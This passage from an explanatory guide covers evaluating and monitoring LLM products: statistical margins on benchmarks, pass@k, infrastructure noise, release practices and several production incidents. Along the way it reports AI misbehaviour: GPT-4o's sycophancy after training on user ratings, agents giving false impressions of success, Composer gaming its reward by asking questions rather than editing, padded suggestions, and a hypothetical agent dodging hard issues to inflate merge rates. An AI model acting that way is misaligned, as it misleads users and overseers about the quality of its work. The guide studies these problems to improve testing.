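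Terminal-Bench 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0. The 4.0 leaderboard lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 64.8%, plus or minus 3.1 points, but that margin covers only the variation between runs. If it comes from five trials per task, the within-case variance is about 0.082. For pass-or-fail results, the within-case and between-case variances add up to p × (1 − p), where p is the pass rate, which leaves a between-case variance of 0.146. The middle column below shows the full margin for a score like this. The last column shows the margin for the difference between two similar versions of an agent, assuming the between-case variance of that difference is only 0.03.

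| Trials per task | Margin for one agent's score | Margin for the difference between two similar versions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.5 points | 10.6 points |
| 3 | 10.0 points | 7.0 points |
| 5 | 9.7 points | 6.0 points |
| 20 | 9.3 points | 4.7 points |

Even an unlimited number of trials on the same 66 tasks would leave a margin of 9.2 points for one agent's score. ExpertCrowd-SWE's five runs per model have the same limitation. Running 198 different tasks once each would take the same number of trials as running 66 tasks three times, but would give a margin of 6.7 points.

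Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's developers for leaving this uncertainty out of their published margins. The smaller margin is correct for someone who cares only about those 66 tasks, but the retailer needs the larger one because it wants to know how an agent would do on other work of the same kind.

Repeated trials are more useful for comparisons. Much of the between-case variance cancels out when the same tasks are hard for both versions, and Wang found that most of the remaining variance usually came from differences between trials. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 8 points for a significant result in a paired comparison. Averaging over repeated answers lowered this to between 2 and 4 points. The benefit depends on how similar the versions are, because two agents built on different models may be good at different tasks, and running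 more trials doesn't remove that difference.

### How much does the same agent vary?

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the variation between trials by running coding agents 60,000 times on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token), and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. The best and worst runs of the same combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Someone who compared single runs could easily mistake such a gap for progress.

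Setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation between runs. In theory, the model then always picks the most likely token, but small rounding differences can still change the choice. In one example, two runs produced the same first 93 tokens, then one searched a single file and the other searched a whole folder. The run that searched a single file put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded.

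Setting the temperature to zero can also change what the team is measuring. One model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero. Miller advises against the practice because it can turn variation between trials into variation between cases, which repeated trials can't reduce. For example, a model that answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time may, at a lower temperature, always get the first right and the second wrong.

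Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with the typical variation they observed, detecting a 2-point gain takes about nine full runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36. These numbers apply to the same 500 tasks and don't include the uncertainty about whether the gain would carry over to other tasks.

### Related cases

The formulas above treat the cases as independent, but test suites often contain groups of similar ones. Suppose the assistant's team built its 200 cases from 40 real conversations, with five variations of each. If the assistant misunderstands the rule for opened kettles, it may fail all five kettle cases at once. For groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of:

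1 + (group size − 1) × correlation within a group

With a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and the margin for an 85% pass rate grows from 5 to 8.6 points. If all five variations always had the same result, the team would effectively have 40 cases and a margin of 11 points.

Miller gives a more general formula, the clustered standard error, which also works for groups of different sizes. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Repeated trials of the same task also form a group. Treating five trials of each of 66 tasks as 330 independent cases would give a margin of error of about 5 points for Opus 5.5's score, but the correct margin is almost 10.

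### Trying many prompts on one suite

A team that tries enough prompts will find one that does well by luck. Suppose ten new prompts are exactly as good as the old one. If the team compares each with the old prompt at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is up to 40%. The best-scoring of the ten will also look better than it is. If each pair of new prompts differs on 10% of the 200 cases, the winner will score about 2.4 points above the group's average through luck alone.

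A team can correct for this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.5% for ten prompts. With 20 differing cases, a prompt would need a split of at least 17 to 3. Alternatively, the team can choose the prompt on one part of the suite and test only the winner on the rest, much as it would keep a separate test set for an LLM judge.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses the second method for AI agents that try to improve another agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The improving agents could work with only 36 of the 89 tasks, and the final test used the other 53, chosen to have a similar mix of difficulty. This guards against picking a version that did well by luck, but with 53 tasks, a single score still has a margin of error of about 13 points.

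### Succeeding once or every time

An average pass rate of 75% can describe very different systems. **Pass@k** is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and **pass^k** is the chance that all k succeed. If every case has a 75% chance of passing each time, then for three trials:

pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ = 98%

pass^3 = 0.75³ = 42%

But perhaps the assistant always passes three-quarters of the cases and never passes the rest. Both measures are then 75%, however many trials the team runs:

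| How the cases behave | Average | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each case passes 75% of the time | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Half always pass, half pass every other time | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Three-quarters always pass, the rest never do | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The team therefore has to calculate both measures for each case and then average them. If it ran a case m times and c trials succeeded, the estimates are:

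pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. With five successes in six trials, there are 20 ways to choose three trials, and 10 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 50%. Cubing 5/6 would give 58%, but with so few trials that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

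Real agents fall between the extremes in the table. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If every task had been equally hard, its pass@5 would have been 88% and its pass^5 0.5%.

Anthropic's engineers recommend pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that customers expect to work every time. The retailer's coding agent can use pass@k if its tests can identify the good patch. If an engineer has to review every attempt, the success rate on the first try is more relevant. For the support assistant, the average pass rate measures how many customers get a correct answer, while pass^k measures how reliably the assistant handles the same request correctly over repeated runs. The urgency classifier usually gets one chance at each message, so its recall on a single run matters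 most.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of this kind of reliability. It has 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Each family tests one skill, with small changes in wording, details or layout between questions. The researchers ran 18 models six times on every question.

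The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their estimated chance of getting all four questions in a family right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers, averaged 86%.

Most of that drop came from the variations rather than from repeating the same question. The top five models still scored between 94% and 97.5% when they only had to answer the same question correctly four times. A team that runs its kettle case four times may therefore miss problems that four differently worded kettle cases would reveal.

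The stricter measure also separates models that look similar. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try but 29.4 points behind on whole families. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on whole families from 63.1% to 80.5%, but a team that measured only whether the model succeeded at least once would have seen no improvement, because that score was already close to 100%.

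The researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models had got wrong, so these scores are not typical failure rates. The measure is also severe, since a model that gets 23 of a family's 24 trials right scores 33% for that family. People might not do well on it either. Four people answered the original question in each family, and all four were right in only 63% of the families. Nobody tested whether one person could answer 16 questions in a row correctly.

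### When the computer changes the score

Repeated trials can't correct an error that affects all of them. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic reports that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Each task has a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded its memory limit, while the leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

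Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness under six settings, from strict limits to none. The score was 6 points higher without limits than with the strictest ones, a statistically significant difference. Infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, but this explains only part of the gain. Tripling the allowance cut these failures to 2.1% without clearly changing the score, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the extra memory let the agent use methods that were impossible under tighter limits. In one statistics task, some models first installed several large software packages and ran out of memory before writing any code, while others wrote the calculation themselves and needed very little memory.

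The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the agents ran under documented and matching conditions. Its engineers also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, perhaps because the model responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but they did not measure this formally.

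Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set the resources for version 4.0, so that limits on time and memory rarely decide the result. The retailer should give both versions of its coding agent the same machines and alternate their runs over several days. If it tests the old version on Monday and the new one on Friday, a slow server on Monday could make the new version look better by comparison.

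### Where to spend the testing budget

For the urgency classifier, labeled messages are scarce. Repeated runs are cheap, but they do little to reduce the margin of error if the model nearly always gives the same answer. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the team can average the probability of the correct label, which Miller recommends because it removes the variation between trials entirely. After that, only more labeled messages, especially urgent ones, will reduce the margin of error.

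Evaluation runs for coding agents are expensive. One full evaluation of Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench 4.0's 66 tasks cost about $4,700. Good tasks are also scarce because someone has to build and check each one.

Suppose the retailer can afford 200 runs of each version, which would cost about $5,000 for both at $12.61 a run. With the variances used for the table above, the margin for the difference between two similar versions would be 6.1 points with 200 tasks run once and 7.8 points with 40 tasks run five times. For a fixed number of runs, new tasks always reduce the margin at least as much as repeats. The team can also reuse new tasks in later comparisons, whereas it has to pay for new runs every time the agent changes. Repeats make sense once the team has run out of good tasks, or when writing another would cost more than running the existing ones again.

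If the retailer has only 66 tasks and runs each three times, it can't reliably tell two similar versions apart when their scores differ by less than 7 points. In that case, it makes sense to choose the cheaper version or have an engineer read the patches for tasks where the two versions' results differ.

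## How do teams find out after release that quality has changed?

Suppose the provider of the support assistant's model announces that it will shut the model down in 60 days and recommends a newer version. The retailer has to switch, whether or not the newer version handles refunds better. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for business AI systems, advises treating such a switch as a full release, because a new model may respond differently to the same prompt.

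### When a provider retires a model

Many developers replace a retired model only after it shuts down. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public GitHub projects for changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An estimated 82% of these replacements came after the shutdown date, and popular projects were no quicker than obscure ones. When two people read a sample of the late replacements, they classed only 40% as repairs to a live product. Another 45% looked like planned changes and mentioned no breakage. The paper's abstract therefore overstates the result when it says that the applications had already started failing.

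Longer notice seems to help. For Anthropic models retired with 60 to 76 days' notice, between 79% and 97% of replacements came late, compared with 14% for an OpenAI service retired with a year's notice. But developers had to rewrite code to leave that service, which may have made them plan ahead. For an OpenAI model retired with six months' notice, 97% of replacements still came late.

When a model is retired, the application using it doesn't always show an error. In 14 of 180 genuine replacements, the application had hidden the failure. One program that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. If the code around the urgency classifier treats an error as "not urgent", a shutdown would send every message about a smoking dryer to the ordinary queue. Only 4.5% of the changes Kim found mentioned an evaluation or regression suite, although some developers may have run one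 without mentioning it.

Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed run old models alongside new ones, because a new model can break prompts and workflows fitted to the old one. Once the provider shuts the old model down, the retailer can no longer run both or switch back, so it should finish the whole release while both are available.

### From the test suite to every customer

The team starts with its regression suite. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tursio, whose software turns business questions into database queries, did this. Its prompts passed every regression test on GPT-4-32k, but only 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and didn't fill in what a question only implied. For example, when asked about the "last three months", it left out the instruction to sort the results. After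 the team rewrote the prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. The team also built a set of 110 questions from its customers' real workloads for future upgrades.

Next, the team can use **shadow running**, where the new version runs on live messages but customers see only the old version's replies. This reveals slow responses, high costs and badly formatted output on real requests, but not how customers would react to the new replies. Because customers are answering the old version, the team can compare only one reply at a time. The team also has to disconnect the new version from the refund tool, or every refund would go out twice.

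Shadow running suits the urgency classifier better, because each message needs only one call. Suppose the two versions disagree on 4,000 of the day's million messages. Staff label 400 of those and find that the new version is right on 300 and the old version on the other 100. The new version would make about 2,000 fewer errors a day, though the team should count misses and false alarms separately. This comparison doesn't detect emergencies that both versions miss.

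The team then gives the new version a small share of real traffic, often called a **canary release**. At 1% of conversations, the new version of the assistant handles 200 a day. If it sends refund amounts in a format that the payment system rejects, the team finds out after a few failed refunds instead of hundreds. The team can still miss rare faults. A fault that affects one conversation in 500 has only about a one-in-three chance of occurring on the first day, and somebody still has to notice it.

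An A/B test measures whether customers are better off. The team randomly assigns each customer to one of two versions and keeps them on it. Suppose 12% of customers normally write again within a week. The test needs about 16,600 customers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point at the usual significance level. The assistant serves enough customers in two days, and the team then waits a week to see who writes again. The coding agent handles 30 issues a day, so detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in accepted patches would take more than three weeks.

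The random assignment matters because users who choose a version may use it for different work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports how often agents gave a false impression of success in real coding sessions. The researchers warn against comparing these rates between models, since each model handled a different, non-random set of sessions.

If the test goes well, the team releases the new version to everyone and keeps the old one ready in case of trouble. Switching back stops further damage, but it doesn't recover refunds the assistant has already paid.

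### Monitoring the released system

After release, an LLM judge can grade a daily sample of conversations, with an expert checking some of its verdicts. If the judge grades 500 conversations a day and passes about 80%, the daily pass rate has a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. A fault that ruins 1% of conversations would lower the pass rate by only 0.8 points, so the team would not see it in the daily figure. The team would be more likely to notice the fault if it tracked each type of failure separately.

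Teams can spot some warning signs without grading any output. The urgency classifier normally flags about 29,300 messages a day. If that drops to 20,000, either the classifier or the messages have changed. To find out which, the team can run the same stored cases through the live system every day. If the score on those cases holds steady, the customers' messages probably changed, perhaps because a promotion brought in thousands of questions about delivery. The judge also depends on a model that its provider may update or retire. A stricter judge could lower the assistant's pass rate, so the team should regularly rerun the judge on replies that the expert has already graded.

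Besides reading complaints, a team can learn from what customers do. A customer who writes again about the same order probably didn't get a useful answer the first time. Requests to speak to a person and corrections by the accounts department are similar signs of a problem. But customers who give up don't write again, so a worse assistant can reduce repeat contacts.

### Why thumbs-up ratings mislead

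Suppose 86% of the assistant's 20,000 daily replies are good. One in a hundred customers who get a good reply clicks thumbs up, and one in twenty who get a bad reply clicks thumbs down. The team receives 172 positive ratings and 140 negative ones, so 55% are positive. If a page redesign then doubles how often satisfied customers vote, the positive share rises to 71%, even though the replies haven't changed.

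Even if every customer rated the replies, the ratings would measure how much customers liked them rather than whether they were correct. A customer who asks to return an opened kettle after three weeks will be happier with "Of course, you're absolutely right" than with a correct refusal. The mistake becomes apparent later, when the warehouse sends the kettle back.

OpenAI had this problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI initially assessed that the changes together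 had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the new version. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers and completed the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

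A larger A/B test would probably not have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the test's measures included the same thumbs ratings that the model had trained on. A good result therefore partly showed that the training had worked as designed. A longer test might have caught the problem. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

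OpenAI now says it will block a release over such behaviour even when the A/B results look good, and will give more weight to hands-on testing. The incident is a good reason to take testers' doubts seriously, but it's a single case, and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had doubts about updates that turned out to be fine.

### Faults in Anthropic's servers

Quality can also change when nobody has released a new model. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude, which made some of its answers worse in August and September 2025. The first, starting on August 5, sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased this share, which peaked at 16% on August 31. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese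 characters into English answers. The third, in software that translates the model's calculations for a type of chip, sometimes removed the most likely next token from consideration.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. User reports were confusing because each fault produced different symptoms and affected different models at different rates. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), detailed user reports helped the company identify and isolate the faults.

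The retailer might not have noticed the first fault either. If it had run 200 stored cases through Sonnet 4 each day, one or two a day would have gone to the wrong server at first, and about 32 a day at the peak rate. The number would also have depended on where it bought access, since the misrouting never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service.

Anthropic responded by making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters, which the retailer could copy and run on every reply at almost no cost. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was more struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which each check one small piece of code. He has a point about the chip software, where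 a test can compare the calculated result directly with the correct one and catch an error before it makes an answer noticeably worse.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

| Change | Result of the checks before release | What exposed the problem | Time in use |
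|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | Slightly lower quality, much shorter waits | Users said the agent seemed less intelligent | 34 days |
| Old reasoning deleted after an hour's pause | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff | Users reported forgetfulness and repetition | 15 days |
| Word limits on the agent's messages | No decline in several weeks of testing | A broader set of evaluations | 4 days |

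In the first case, the evaluations detected a small loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, so the team could have taken their behaviour as approval if it had ignored their complaints.

The second change contained a bug. Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead, it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, so the agent gradually lost the record of why it had chosen its actions. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. A test suite can easily miss such a bug because stored cases usually run without pauses. The retailer could add a case in which an engineer returns to the agent after more than an hour.

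The word limits capped the agent's text between tool calls at 25 words. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the agent's instructions to measure the effect of each one, and in one evaluation both models tested scored 3% lower with the limits in place. A drop in one of several evaluations could be chance, but this is less likely because both models showed it, and removing the limits had little downside.

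Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. The decline looked random because several changes were affecting different users at different times. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on the complaints on April 14, two days before the company released the word limits. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the agent's instructions. It will also use a more gradual release for changes that might reduce quality, and have more of its staff use exactly the version that customers have.

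### Accepted suggestions and merged code

Tools that suggest code while a developer types get an answer within seconds, because the developer either accepts the suggestion or doesn't. Cursor uses these answers to train its Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and zero for showing nothing. If a suggestion has a chance p of being accepted, the expected reward for showing it is:

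0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion whenever the chance is below 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both changes are relative to the old model, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company originally tuned its Copilot tool for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour lots of short, simple suggestions. GitHub has also published A/B results for three releases of a Copilot feature that predicts a developer's next edit. The last column below multiplies the first two changes, on the assumption that both are relative and that the number of requests stayed the same:

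| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| Copilot, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |

The November release had the highest acceptance rate but the fewest accepted suggestions, while the April release had the lowest rate but the most accepted suggestions. The later releases may still have been improvements, because developers had complained about too many suggestions. If Cursor's old model showed 1,000 suggestions and developers accepted 300, the new one would show 790 and they would accept 303, so rejections would fall from 700 to 487. Developers would face far fewer interruptions, but this doesn't show that the accepted code is any better.

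Developers often accept a suggestion and then delete it, so checking whether the code is still there later is a stricter test than counting acceptances. GitHub now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep, which rose by 20% with a newer model. A tool could raise this count by writing longer code. During training, an early version of GitHub's model learned to pad its suggestions with comments, and the company added a penalty to stop this.

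Cursor uses a similar measure for its agent model, Composer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report, without margins of error, an A/B test in which the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. At one point, Composer learned to ask a question whenever an edit looked risky, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The team changed the reward after noticing that the agent was making fewer and fewer edits.

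For an agent that handles whole issues, the retailer can count how many pull requests its engineers merge and how many they later revert. A merge requires a reviewer's approval, which METR's maintainers often withheld from patches that passed the tests. Each signal can still improve for the wrong reasons:

| Signal | When it arrives | How it can improve without better code |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion accepted | Within seconds | The tool shows only short or obvious suggestions |
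| Code kept | After hours or weeks | The tool adds comments, or nobody looks at the file again |
| Pull request merged | After hours or days | The agent avoids hard issues, or busy reviewers check less |
| Pull request not reverted | After weeks or months | Engineers fix the fault in a new pull request |

Suppose the retailer's agent submits patches for all 30 of a day's issues and engineers merge 18, or 60%. A new version declines the 12 hardest issues and submits 18 patches, of which engineers merge 15, or 83%. The merge rate rises by 23 points, but the engineers now have to fix 15 issues themselves instead of 12.
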